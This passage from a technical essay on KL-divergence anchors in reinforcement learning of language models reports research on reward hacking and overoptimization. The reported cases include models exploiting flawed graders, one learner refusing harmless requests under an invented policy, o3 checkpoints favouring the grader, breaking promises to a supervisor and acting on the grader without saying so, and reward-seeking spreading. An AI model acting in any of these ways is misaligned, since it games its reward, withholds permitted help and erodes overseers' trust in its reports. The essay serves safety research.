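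The anchor disappears from the gradient because its probabilities don't depend on the learner's parameters. The remaining term averages zero, whatever the weight. A developer who made this mistake could raise the weight a hundredfold, see no benefit and conclude that anchoring is useless.

GRPO, a popular algorithm for training reasoning models, adds $k_3$ to the loss. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares the gradient of $k_3$ with the correct one. Each is the gradient of a sampled token's log-probability multiplied by a coefficient. The penalty lowers the token's probability when the coefficient is positive and raises it when the coefficient is negative.

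| Learner's probability divided by anchor's | Correct coefficient | Coefficient with $k_3$ in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | −9 |
| 0.01 | −4.61 | −99 |

With $k_3$ in the loss, the penalty pushes about equally hard on a token that has become 10 times as likely and one that has become 100 times as likely. But it pushes very hard on a token that has become far less likely, in the rare cases where the learner still samples it. Shah and colleagues show that the average effect is the gradient of a forward KL divergence for each token. Many experiments that report a reverse KL penalty have therefore used something closer to a forward one, so the exponential solution doesn't describe their optimum.

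Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics with four versions of the penalty:

- With $k_1$ in the reward, training was stable and test scores were highest.
- With $k_3$ in the loss, training was also stable, but scores were lower. At a weight of 0.05, Qwen's scores with the correct gradient were 6% higher on mathematics and 19% higher on science questions from outside the training subject, in relative terms.
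- With $k_1$ in the loss, Qwen performed about as well as with no penalty at low weights and became unstable at high ones. Llama was unstable at most weights.
- With $k_3$ in the reward, training partly or completely collapsed at every weight.

Even with the correct gradient, higher penalty weights lowered the scores, so fixing the estimator doesn't stop the anchor from hurting performance. The penalty did help in *asynchronous* training, where the learner trains on answers generated by older copies of itself. Large projects train this way to save time. In a test with very old copies, training was unstable without a penalty and stable with either $k_1$ in the reward or $k_3$ in the loss.

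Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out another error caused by old samples in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*: GRPO does not correct the penalty for the samples' age. If a token's probability has doubled since an older copy of the model generated it, the penalty on that token should count double. The researchers corrected this error, changed the clipping and updated the anchor regularly. Their method beat DAPO, the best-known recipe without a penalty, by up to 6 points on AIME 2024 and 2025, though this result doesn't isolate the penalty's contribution.

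These errors affect the evidence on resets too. Ackermann and colleagues put a public software library's standard penalty in the loss, and Shah and colleagues list that library among those with incorrect gradients. The KL penalty might have done better with a correct gradient, and the falling weight and the resets might not have had exactly the same optimum. The published accounts of ProRL disagree. *Scaling Up RL* prints the $k_3$ formula, while Liu and colleagues state that ProRL used $k_2$ in the loss, which gives the correct gradient when the samples are fresh. If the training used $k_3$, rare tokens whose probability the learner had reduced to nearly zero could have caused some of the sudden jumps in divergence that prompted resets.

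A developer can catch the worst of these mistakes by raising the anchor weight tenfold in a short run and checking that the learner's divergence from the anchor falls. If it doesn't, comparing runs with and without the anchor can't show whether anchoring helps.

### New abilities or better use of old ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a language model new abilities or mostly makes it more reliable at what it could already do, called *sharpening*. If the effect is mostly sharpening, a developer who weakens or removes the anchor can expect a more reliable model, but not one that can solve new problems.

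The usual test is to give both models many attempts at each problem. Suppose the original model solves a problem in 1% of attempts and training raises this to 50%. With 256 attempts, the original still succeeds at least once 92% of the time, and the trained model practically always does. An advantage that shrinks with more attempts is a sign of sharpening, while one that persists suggests that the trained model can solve a wider range of problems.

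Wu and colleagues' measurements, described earlier, mostly showed sharpening. Matrenok and colleagues found the same pattern on the 2026 competition mentioned earlier, which their models could not have seen in their initial training. Ordinary training gave its largest gains on a single attempt, and the gains shrank as the number of attempts grew. In code generation, the original model caught up with the trained one when both were given enough attempts. GRPO, one of the algorithms they used, had no KL penalty in these tests, so removing the anchor doesn't by itself prevent sharpening. Rewarding success in any of several attempts reduced sharpening, with or without an anchor.

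NVIDIA's researchers took the other side, claiming in the title of their ProRL paper that prolonged training "expands reasoning boundaries in large language models". The large gains in *Scaling Up RL* are consistent with that claim, but they are gains in average score, which could come from a new ability or from a more reliable old one. The model often made no meaningful progress on the hardest kinds of puzzle, which the researchers attributed to missing reasoning skills or background knowledge. They suggested giving the model additional training examples before it practices.

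*ARMOR* provides some evidence that long training need not narrow a model further. With 16 attempts per problem, the average score rose from 60.5% to 62.3% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 70.6% to 72.2% for the 8-billion-parameter model. But these gains are relative to an earlier stage of reinforcement learning, not the original model, so some of the range lost in that stage may still be missing. Sixteen attempts are also too few to reveal rare successes.

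Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. Every answer starts with some probability above zero, so making a one-in-a-million answer common could count as either sharpening or a new ability. Matrenok and colleagues accept that success over many attempts doesn't prove that a model has found a new way of reasoning. Their experiments and those of Wu and colleagues used models of at most 14 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about what much larger models gain from longer training.

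## How far the anchor protects against a wrong reward

An anchor that lowers the measured reward may also limit the damage from errors in that reward, so a developer should find out how much protection it gives before removing it. The protection depends mostly on how likely an exploit is under the anchor.

### The rise and fall of true reward

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) made the problem measurable by replacing human judges with a large "gold" reward network, whose scores counted as the true reward. The gold network chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs of answers to written instructions. Smaller proxy networks learned to predict those choices, and a language model with 1.2 billion parameters then trained on a proxy's scores.

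As training went on, the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, the gain in gold reward follows

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy network and its training data. The peak is at $\log d=a/b-1$, and the curve around it has the same shape for any positive $a$ and $b$. At half the peak's KL divergence, the learner already has 95% of the largest possible gain. It has 92% at twice the peak's divergence, 61% at four times and nothing at 7.4 times. A developer who doesn't know where the peak is therefore loses less by stopping too early than by stopping too late. (The formula probably fails very close to the starting point.)

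Larger proxy networks and more comparisons gave higher gold rewards. A learner with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold reward at almost the same divergence as the smaller one, so the larger of these two learners did not exploit the proxy more. Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may no longer hold once models can manipulate the proxy deliberately.

A safe distance for one training method may not be safe for another. The researchers also tested *best-of-n* sampling, in which the initial model writes $n$ answers and the program keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Its divergence from the initial model is at most $\log n-(n-1)/n$, or about 10 nats for 60,000 answers. Reinforcement learning diverged much further before it reached the same rewards, and also before it over-optimized.

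### Whether the penalty beats early stopping

Most of these experiments had no KL penalty. In a separate test, Gao and colleagues varied the penalty's weight and found that the gold reward at a given distance did not measurably change. The penalty made the learner stop moving away sooner, much as ending training early would. It also let the learner reach a higher proxy reward at the same distance, so the proxy became more misleading. They caution that the result could be particularly sensitive to training settings. The test also used only one size of learner and one size of proxy.

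If the result holds generally, a developer can get the same protection by training without an anchor, saving checkpoints and choosing the one with the highest true reward. Choosing the best checkpoint and choosing a good anchor weight both require a measure of true reward, which may not exist for an agent more skilled than its graders.

Comparing anchored and unanchored models only at the end of training can't show whether the penalty beats early stopping. When a language model graded mathematics answers in the experiment by Ackermann and colleagues, the larger learner's accuracy collapsed only without an anchor. Training with the anchor was therefore better than training too long without one, but an early checkpoint of the unanchored learner might have done as well.

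The same rise and fall occurs in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward network. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula above fit their win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) reports that a corrected penalty gave better results at a lower divergence, and compares the penalty's effect to early stopping.

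### Newer graders and newer exploits

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the basic experiment with newer models in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open language model from OpenAI, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges to predict its scores, then trained three language models on those judges' scores. When the smaller judges scored answers without reasoning first, every learner eventually exploited its judge. Larger judges delayed this and raised the peak gold-judge score.

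They then tried KL weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 with the largest of these judges. All the learners still exploited the judge in a similar way. They put the KL penalty in the loss, so the incorrect gradient described in the previous section may have weakened the penalty.

With judges that reasoned before scoring, the gold judge's scores kept rising, but the learners were deceiving the gold judge as well. One learner refused harmless requests, invented a policy that forbade them, and praised its own refusal. On the creative-writing part of a public benchmark with a different judge, GPT-4.1, it beat the baseline model about 90% of the time. These results show that a second, stronger model isn't always a safe substitute for the true reward in a branch test. The runs had no KL penalty, so they don't show whether an anchor would have prevented the deception.

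*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) rewarded a model for confidence in its own answers, which is a very poor proxy for writing correct code. With a KL penalty weight of 0.005, accuracy peaked at 15.0% and was 13.0% at step 80. Without the penalty, accuracy had fallen to 9.3% by step 200. The comparison is weak because the steps differ, but the paper also reports that the penalty slowed the growth in confidence without fully preventing the decline in accuracy.

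The penalty worked much better in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a study of how behavior learned under one system prompt spreads to others. The researchers trained a small Qwen model on programming problems with a flawed grader. The grader accepted any solution that came with its own test function, as long as the function ran without an error, so the model could get full marks with an empty test.

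| Training | Correct solutions | Solutions that exploited the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.0% | 0.0% |
| No anchor | 45.4% | 49.8% |
| Ordinary KL penalty, weight 0.05 | 40.7% | 0.0% |
| KL penalty only under the default prompt | 44.2% | 0.2% |

The ordinary penalty eliminated the exploit but kept only about a third of the gain in accuracy. That share is uncertain because accuracy varied between unanchored runs with a standard deviation of 6.3 points. In the last row, the model practiced under a prompt that described it as a programmer, but the penalty applied only to answers it gave with no system prompt. This left it freer to improve as a programmer, and the exploit still almost never appeared. The researchers suspect that the penalty made the exploit less likely during practice, so training had fewer chances to reinforce it.

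The ordinary penalty may have worked the same way. If the exploit earned one more unit of reward than an honest failure, then at a penalty weight of 0.05 it would still come out ahead as long as it added less than 20 nats of divergence. Writing an empty test function probably adds less than that. The penalty may have kept the learner from finding the exploit while leaving it worth using, in which case the learner could still find it with longer training.

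### How far a reward network can be trusted

More human comparisons make a proxy reward safer to optimize, but the safe distance grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model training as choosing among many possible answers with the help of $M$ comparisons. They assume that the true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a policy stays within $D$ nats of the initial model, its gain in true reward is at most

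$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{D,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $D$ exceeds the logarithm, the comparisons contain too little information to support a larger gain, and further optimization risks exploiting the proxy. Ten times as many comparisons raise the useful distance by only $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats.

To test this, they trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter reward network. They used best-of-n sampling and applied the exponential solution directly to a pool of sampled answers. The peak true reward closely followed the square root of $\log M$, although for the smallest proxy $\log M$ itself fit almost as well. They did no reinforcement learning, which typically uses more divergence for the same gain, so their distances can't be assumed to apply to a training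 run.

Collecting new comparisons as the learner changes also helps. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a small language model in four rounds. In each round, a gold network labeled the current model's answers and a new proxy learned from the labels. Over-optimization shrank from round to round, especially when each proxy trained on all the labels so far, but some remained after the fourth. Restarting the learner from the original model each round was the most robust method. Learners that started from later versions often failed to recover from early over-optimization, so a developer who resets the anchor should check that the new one hasn't already learned an exploit.

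### The price of a rare behavior

Why can a learner change so much while its KL divergence stays small? Suppose that the anchor behaves in a certain way in a fraction $q$ of episodes, and the learner does so in a fraction $p$. The smallest divergence that allows this is

$$p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

Making the behavior certain requires a KL divergence of $\ln(1/q)$ from the anchor, where $q$ is the probability that the anchor shows the behavior in an episode. If the anchor shows it once in a million episodes, that is 13.8 nats. Making it happen in half of episodes requires 6.2 nats, and a limit of 10 nats allows it in 76% of episodes.

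The total doesn't depend on the length of the episode, as long as $q$ is the probability of the whole behavior. Language models tend to continue a pattern once it has started, so most of the total may come from the first few words. An total of 13.8 nats averages 0.014 nats per token over 1,000 tokens, and 0.00014 over 100,000. A developer who watches only the average per token could easily miss a complete change in behavior.

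Multiplying this divergence by the anchor weight gives the penalty in units of reward. At a weight of 0.05, the penalty for making a one-in-a-million behavior certain is 0.69. At 0.001, it is 0.014, and almost any exploit would gain more reward than that. Resets reduce the penalty further. If training makes the behavior happen once in 100 episodes before a reset, making it certain afterward adds only 4.6 nats of divergence.

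We can use the same formula to work out what a KL limit guarantees. Suppose a developer limits the total divergence to 10 nats and wants to be sure that a harmful behavior occurs in at most 1% of episodes. The anchor's probability of that behavior would have to be below about $10^{-437}$, or below about $10^{-46}$ with a limit of 1 nat. These figures are for the worst case, in which the learner uses all of the allowed divergence to make the harmful behavior more likely, but a learner rewarded for that behavior has an incentive to do this.

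### What an imitator cannot rule out

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) explains why an anchor trained on trusted people's behavior may not penalize an action enough to prevent it, even if those people never take that action.

Part of the problem is that KL divergences don't add up the way ordinary distances do. Suppose people never take an action, and an imitator gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. The divergence of the people from the imitator is only 0.001 nats, so the imitator is very accurate by the measure that behavior cloning minimizes. A learner that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes does what they never do.

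The main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that predicts by *Solomonoff induction*. This method considers every computer program that could have produced the observed behavior. It gives shorter programs more weight, halving the weight for each extra bit of length, and updates the weights as evidence arrives. No real computer can carry it out. The argument has five steps:

1. The imitator watches trusted people and gives weight to many programs that explain their behavior.
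2. For each program, there is a slightly longer one that behaves identically until some new event happens, and from then on pursues the highest reward.
3. Before the event, both programs make the same predictions, so no amount of past data can favor one over the other.
4. The longer program has less weight only because of its extra length. If the addition takes 20 bits to write, the imitator must give it at least about a millionth of the original program's weight.
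5. Once the event happens, the learner can follow the reward-seeking addition. Because the imitator already gives this behavior some weight, the learner's total divergence is limited.

The theorem says that whenever a new event $E$ occurs, some policy earns more than any chosen target $v$ below the maximum, with a divergence from the imitator $\xi$ of less than

$$c+\ell(U)+\ell(E)+\ell\big(v\,\xi(h)\big)\ \text{bits}$$

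Here $\ell$ is the length of the shortest program that computes its argument, $U$ is the reward function, $h$ is the history so far, and $c$ is a constant for the code that searches for a good policy. A bit is 0.69 nats, so 20 bits would be 13.9 nats, almost exactly the number of nats a one-in-a-million behavior requires.

A real program that plans ahead would probably need hundreds or thousands of bits, so the bound could still be large. The last term is also hard to estimate, though Cohen and colleagues note that the target can be chosen to make it simpler. But the bound doesn't grow with how long the agent keeps acting after the event. At 1,000 bits, or 693 nats, the average over a million actions would be less than 0.001 nats per action.

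More demonstrations add surprisingly little protection. The number of demonstrations doesn't appear in the bound, and extra data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions even after training on huge datasets.

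The theorem matters most where near-maximum reward requires something bad, such as taking control of the reward signal. In that case, a moderate KL limit wouldn't be safe even with perfect imitation of past human behavior. The theorem doesn't show that every high-reward policy is harmful.

### The teacher who stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real language model. An agent played a teacher talking with a student, and it earned more reward when a sentiment classifier rated the student's replies as more positive. Mixtral-8x7B played the student and also served as the teacher's anchor. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

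The researchers first tried an ordinary penalty with a fixed weight, but they couldn't find a weight that worked. With a small weight, the penalty was too weak to matter once the agent found a high-reward strategy, and a larger one kept the agent from learning at all. They then built a policy network that could never exceed a fixed total divergence, and trained agents with limits of 10 and 20 nats.

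The agents learned to say nothing, because the classifier gave an empty student reply a neutral score of 0.5 and short turns left room for more replies. The 20-nat agents used much of their allowance at the start to establish mutual silence, which was then likely to continue under the anchor. They also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more empty turns. The 10-nat agents used almost all of their allowance trying to establish this pattern, but only partly succeeded.

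GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of conversations without being limited to the sentiment score:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor and 10-nat agent | Anchor, 84.7% | Anchor, 71.0% |
| Anchor and 20-nat agent | Anchor, 88.7% | Anchor, 96.0% |
| 10-nat and 20-nat agents | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

The 95% margins of error are at most about 5 points. By this measure, the anchor limited the damage but did not prevent it. Agents with the smaller allowance did better than those with the larger one, but much worse than the anchor.

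A 10-nat limit allows an agent to always do something the anchor would do in only 1 in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher would repeatedly respond to a student with silence in even 1 in 22,000 human conversations. If they are right, the agents' behavior was further from people's than from the anchor's. In longer conversations with the same total limit, the 10-nat agents left turns empty about as often and the 20-nat agents did so more often, even though the average divergence per token was lower.

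The experiment supports only part of the theorem. It shows an agent finding a simple behavior to which the anchor gave a low but nonzero probability, and continuing it with little further divergence from the anchor. It doesn't confirm that the best policies for a given reward are generally simple. The experiment used weak agents, only one reward and only one anchor, and the researchers discarded one of the four 10-nat agents because it earned much less reward than the others. The anchor was also a general predictor of text, not a careful imitation of good teachers. A later section describes a different imitator that asks for help when it is unsure, which would avoid the problem in theory.

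### Errors with heavy tails

A KL penalty can fail even more completely if the reward has rare, enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and examines how often large errors occur under the anchor. An error is *heavy-tailed* if its probability falls more slowly than any exponential as its size increases, and *light-tailed* otherwise.

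A learner can raise its average proxy reward by 10 units by giving answers whose proxy reward is $t$ units too high only $10/t$ of the time. The table compares the penalty for departing from the anchor when the anchor gives such answers with probability $1/t^2$ (heavy-tailed) and with probability $e^{-t}$ (light-tailed).

| Size of error | How often the learner uses it | Cost with a heavy tail | Cost with a light tail |
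|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 nats | 10.0 nats |

With a heavy tail, the learner can gain the same proxy reward while diverging arbitrarily little from the anchor, and its true performance stays almost the same as the anchor's. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Raising the anchor weight doesn't rule out such policies, because their divergence is almost zero, but training might not find them.

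If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit. But independence is a strong assumption. Suppose the proxy is accurate for unusually good and unusually bad answers, and makes large errors only on mediocre ones. Choosing answers with extremely high proxy scores would then select mediocre answers that the proxy overrates, even if the errors are light-tailed and average zero.

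The available evidence suggests that real reward networks are usually light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward networks. Scores for ordinary model-written text looked roughly normally distributed, while one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text that one of the networks would score extremely high. A policy that produced the best text they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of more than 13 nats from the anchor, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. They could search only a tiny fraction of possible texts, and both networks are small by current standards.

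If reward networks have light tails, heavy-tailed errors probably did not cause the falling curves that Gao and colleagues found. Kwa and colleagues think the more likely cause is that errors depend on the true reward, for example because text that the proxy overrates also tends to be bad.

Limiting the range of the reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart but not ordinary reward hacking. The judges in Liu and colleagues' experiment could give at most 9 points, and the learners still exploited them. A limit can also create a new error when extreme outcomes matter. A trading agent with capped rewards, for instance, would have no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

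### Other ways to measure the distance

Despite these failures, not every other measure would be a good replacement for KL divergence. *Total variation distance* measures how much probability has moved between actions, regardless of how rare those actions were. If a developer lets the learner move 1% of its probability, the learner can put all of it on the action with the highest reward, even if trusted people would never take that action. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, only the actions with the highest reward become more likely, even if the anchor is a perfect copy of the trusted people. With the same perfect anchor, a KL limit would rule out any action those people never take.

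A stricter measure can help with heavy tails. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose the *Rényi divergence*, which penalizes large increases in rare behavior more heavily. The version of order 2 is

$$D_2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\log\sum_y\frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

In the heavy-tailed example above, the order-2 penalty is about 4.6 nats in every row, while the KL penalty falls toward zero. But if the anchor's probability fell as $1/t^{1.5}$ instead, the order-2 penalty would also shrink to zero. Zhang and colleagues prove guarantees for a family of tails that fall faster than these. In their experiments, higher-order penalties kept the proxy and the true reward in closer agreement than a KL penalty did, but they had to create the heavy tails artificially or deliberately attack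 the reward network.

Neither measure helps with an exploit that is already common under the anchor. A developer facing such an exploit needs a better reward, a penalty on the situations the agent reaches, or a method such as gradient regularization.

### When to rely on the anchor

Before removing an anchor, a developer can estimate how well it protects against a known exploit, such as one found through red-teaming or a short unanchored run. The developer estimates the probability that the anchor produces the exploit in any form, then multiplies the absolute value of that probability's logarithm by the anchor weight. If the product is larger than the extra reward from the exploit, the anchor protects against it, and removing the anchor would remove that protection. The anchor also provides protection when it is the trusted policy itself, or when a program gives a forbidden action a probability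 of exactly zero.

When the reward comes from a learned network or a language model judge, the anchor usually gives only partial protection. The learner takes longer to reach the point where true reward starts to fall, but the developer still needs an independent measure to know when to stop. The developer can check whether the anchor does anything that early stopping wouldn't by comparing checkpoints trained with and without the penalty at the same divergence. If it doesn't, saved checkpoints and regular independent testing can replace it.

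The anchor offers little real protection when the exploit is simple, the episodes are long and the anchor's weight is very small. At the weight of 0.0001 that NVIDIA used for reasoning models, the penalty for raising a behavior's probability from one in a million to certainty is 0.0014 units of reward. That weight may still help keep training stable, but it does not justify trusting a flawed grader.

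## What else is lost as the agent leaves human behavior

Even an error-free grader scores only what its designers chose to score. A program that checks the final answer to a mathematics problem gives the same reward whether or not a person could follow the working. The reward also doesn't show why the agent behaved as it did, or whether it can still do what it could do before training. An anchor constrains some of what the reward misses because it applies to everything the agent writes or does, so a developer who weakens it needs to measure those things separately.

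### Readable reasoning

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, starting from a model that had only learned to predict text and rewarding correct final answers and a required format. In January 2025, it released R1-Zero and its successor, R1, and reported that R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek first trained on readable worked examples, then added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. That reward slightly lowered performance. It is also a narrow measure of legibility, because a text can be entirely in English and still make no sense to a reader.

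R1-Zero's training objective included a KL penalty, so a missing anchor did not cause its language mixing. But a weak anchor may not protect readability much. At the weight of 0.001 that DeepSeek used for R1, the penalty for a one-in-a-million behavior is 0.014 units of reward. Training would favor an unreadable style that rare if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 1.4 percentage points. The anchor protects readability better if it assigns low probability to every line of the unreadable text.

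Researchers at OpenAI had a related problem with o3, a reasoning model. Late in a capabilities-focused training run, the model wrote such elaborate reasoning about tests and graders that the researchers found it hard to tell whether it had concluded that it was being evaluated. Some of its wording had also drifted from ordinary English, as in one published excerpt that includes "still using code to compute is parted of conversation". These examples were selected, so they don't show how common the problem was.

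Readable reasoning can also leave out important information. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) examined two checkpoints from the o3 run on tests that tempt a model to please its grader. The models wrote about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts, but their final actions targeted the grader in 39% to 42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, the model acted to satisfy the grader without writing about it. A developer who restores readable wording would still need to check actions as well as explanations.

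### Whom the model tries to please

If users and the grader want the same thing, a model that serves users and one that serves the grader behave identically. Højmark and colleagues told them apart by changing what the model had learned about its grader. They generated thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, that described a fictional world. In one version, OpenAI's automatic grader favors a certain style of Python code and OpenAI's leadership favors the opposite style. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences swapped. If $R$ is the rate at which a copy uses style $f$, the basic measure is

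$$R(\text{grader for } f,\ \text{leadership against})-R(\text{grader against } f,\ \text{leadership for})$$

A positive result means the model follows the grader more than the leadership. The documents have to include both preferences because a model that learned only the grader's preference could reasonably infer that everyone else shared it.

To check the measure, the researchers trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The measure identified the right party in most tests, except with the copy trained to please users, which leaned slightly toward the grader in three of four tests.

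They then applied the method to four checkpoints of o3's capabilities run, which included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later checkpoints followed the grader more strongly when it conflicted with each of three rivals: users, leadership and a fictional EU law. This increase was clear in some tests and uncertain in others. The checkpoints' behavior changed much less when the rivals conflicted with each other, so the later checkpoints had not just become more responsive to everything in the documents.

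Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then faced a coding task that it could complete only by using the tool. The table gives the share of attempts in which it broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Learned that the grader rewards finishing the task | Learned that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
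| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The 87% is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it saw any of the documents, so the documents did not teach it to break promises. Its behavior changed more when it learned that the grader rewards honesty. It then mostly kept its promises, even though the same documents described a leadership that wanted the task finished. A second test, about falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern.

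These results don't show that a missing or weak anchor caused the change. Højmark and colleagues attribute it to reinforcement learning on outcomes, and they compare earlier and later stages of a single run, which can't separate the effect of the anchor from the effect of more practice. Evidence from another model also counts against blaming the anchor. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports an independent researcher's attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3 before and after its reinforcement learning, which did not find the effect. According to Ackermann and colleagues, Olmo 3's developers had removed the KL penalty, so training without a penalty doesn't always make a model follow its grader more. However, Højmark and colleagues warn that a null result on a new model may mean only that the documents did not work well on it.

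An anchor could still matter indirectly. Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained with a flawed grader until they learned to cheat by editing the unit tests. In a test of one coding habit, the average shift toward the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. If learning to cheat strengthens a model's tendency to follow its grader, an anchoring penalty that keeps the model from finding the cheat might prevent some of that increase. Testing this would require training models with and without the anchor, using the same flawed grader.

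### How a habit spreads without a reward of its own

Developers rarely reward a model for thinking about its grader. The habit can spread anyway if answers that show it earn more reward on average. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait changes in a population:

$$\Delta\bar s=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,s)+\mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta s]}{\bar w}$$

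Here $s$ measures the trait in each answer, $w$ is how strongly training reinforces that answer, and bars denote averages. The covariance is positive when training reinforces answers with the trait more strongly. The other term covers changes in the trait as the model passes from one generation of answers to the next.

Suppose that 10% of a model's answers reason about the grader, and that these pass 60% of the time while the others pass 50%. If training keeps only the passing answers, the share that reason about the grader rises only slightly, to $0.06/0.51$, or 11.8%. But suppose this habit carries over to new questions and keeps the same advantage there. Each round then multiplies the habit's odds by 1.2, and after about 12 rounds it appears in half of all answers. A trick with the same advantage in only one of ten environments would take about 111 rounds to become as common overall.

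This is one reason to expect varied training to favor general strategies. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, 2026) introduces *trait selection decomposition*, a framework that measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that with a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis from a toy model in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training is diverse enough. A toy model can show that this mechanism is possible, but not how quickly it operates in a large language model.

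The exponential solution shows what an anchor does to this process. For a policy at the penalized optimum, cutting the anchor weight $\beta$ by a small fraction $\delta$ changes the average level of a trait by about

$$\frac{\delta}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}(r,s)$$

which is the earlier formula for the gain in reward, with the trait in place of one copy of the reward. A stronger anchor therefore slows the spread of every trait that goes along with reward, wanted or unwanted. It doesn't reverse the direction. *Trait Hitchhiking* used a small KL penalty in one of its experiments, so researchers have studied this kind of selection in anchored training too.

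A developer can also use these formulas before lowering the weight, by scoring a sample of the learner's answers for a worrying trait, such as deception or reasoning about graders, and measuring the covariance between that score and the reward. If the covariance is clearly positive, further training will probably make the trait more common. A covariance near zero doesn't rule this out, because a trait can also spread through changes in related behavior.

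### Skills the new task does not use

An agent that improves at one task can get worse at others, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that the agent's distance from its starting model predicts how much it forgets, even though the paper measured that distance only on the new task.

In one study, researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. For each task they compared reinforcement learning with supervised training on example answers, using dozens of settings. They then tested the language models on unrelated benchmarks and the robot on opening and closing drawers. Reinforcement learning left the old abilities nearly unchanged. Supervised training reached similar scores on the new tasks but lost much more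 of the old abilities, especially in mathematics. The reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty, so the old skills survived without an explicit anchor.

The reason is that reinforcement learning starts from answers that the model already gives. Shenfeld and colleagues illustrate this with pictures of handwritten digits, where the model should name any even digit when the picture shows an even digit, and any odd digit when it shows an odd one. Suppose that for a picture of a 4, the model names some even digit 80% of the time and names 0 only 2% of the time. Dropping the odd answers and keeping the even ones in their present proportions gives a reverse divergence of $\ln(1/0.8)$, or 0.22 nats. Supervised training on the label 0 would teach the model to always answer 0, which is also correct but gives a divergence of $\ln 50$, or 3.9 nats.

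They prove that keeping only the original policy's correct answers gives the always-correct policy closest to it in reverse KL divergence. With pass/fail rewards, the exponential solution also converges to this policy as the anchor weight approaches zero. They also prove that unpenalized reinforcement learning converges to the closest successful policy the model can represent. This second proof requires a mathematically convenient set of policies, which neural networks don't provide, so the experiments are better evidence for real models.

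In the digit task, forward KL divergence from the starting model explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and reverse divergence explained 93%. Measures of how much the network's parameters had changed explained only 34% to 58%. For the language models, forward divergence explained 71%, which makes it a useful predictor, though it could still be far off in a single case.

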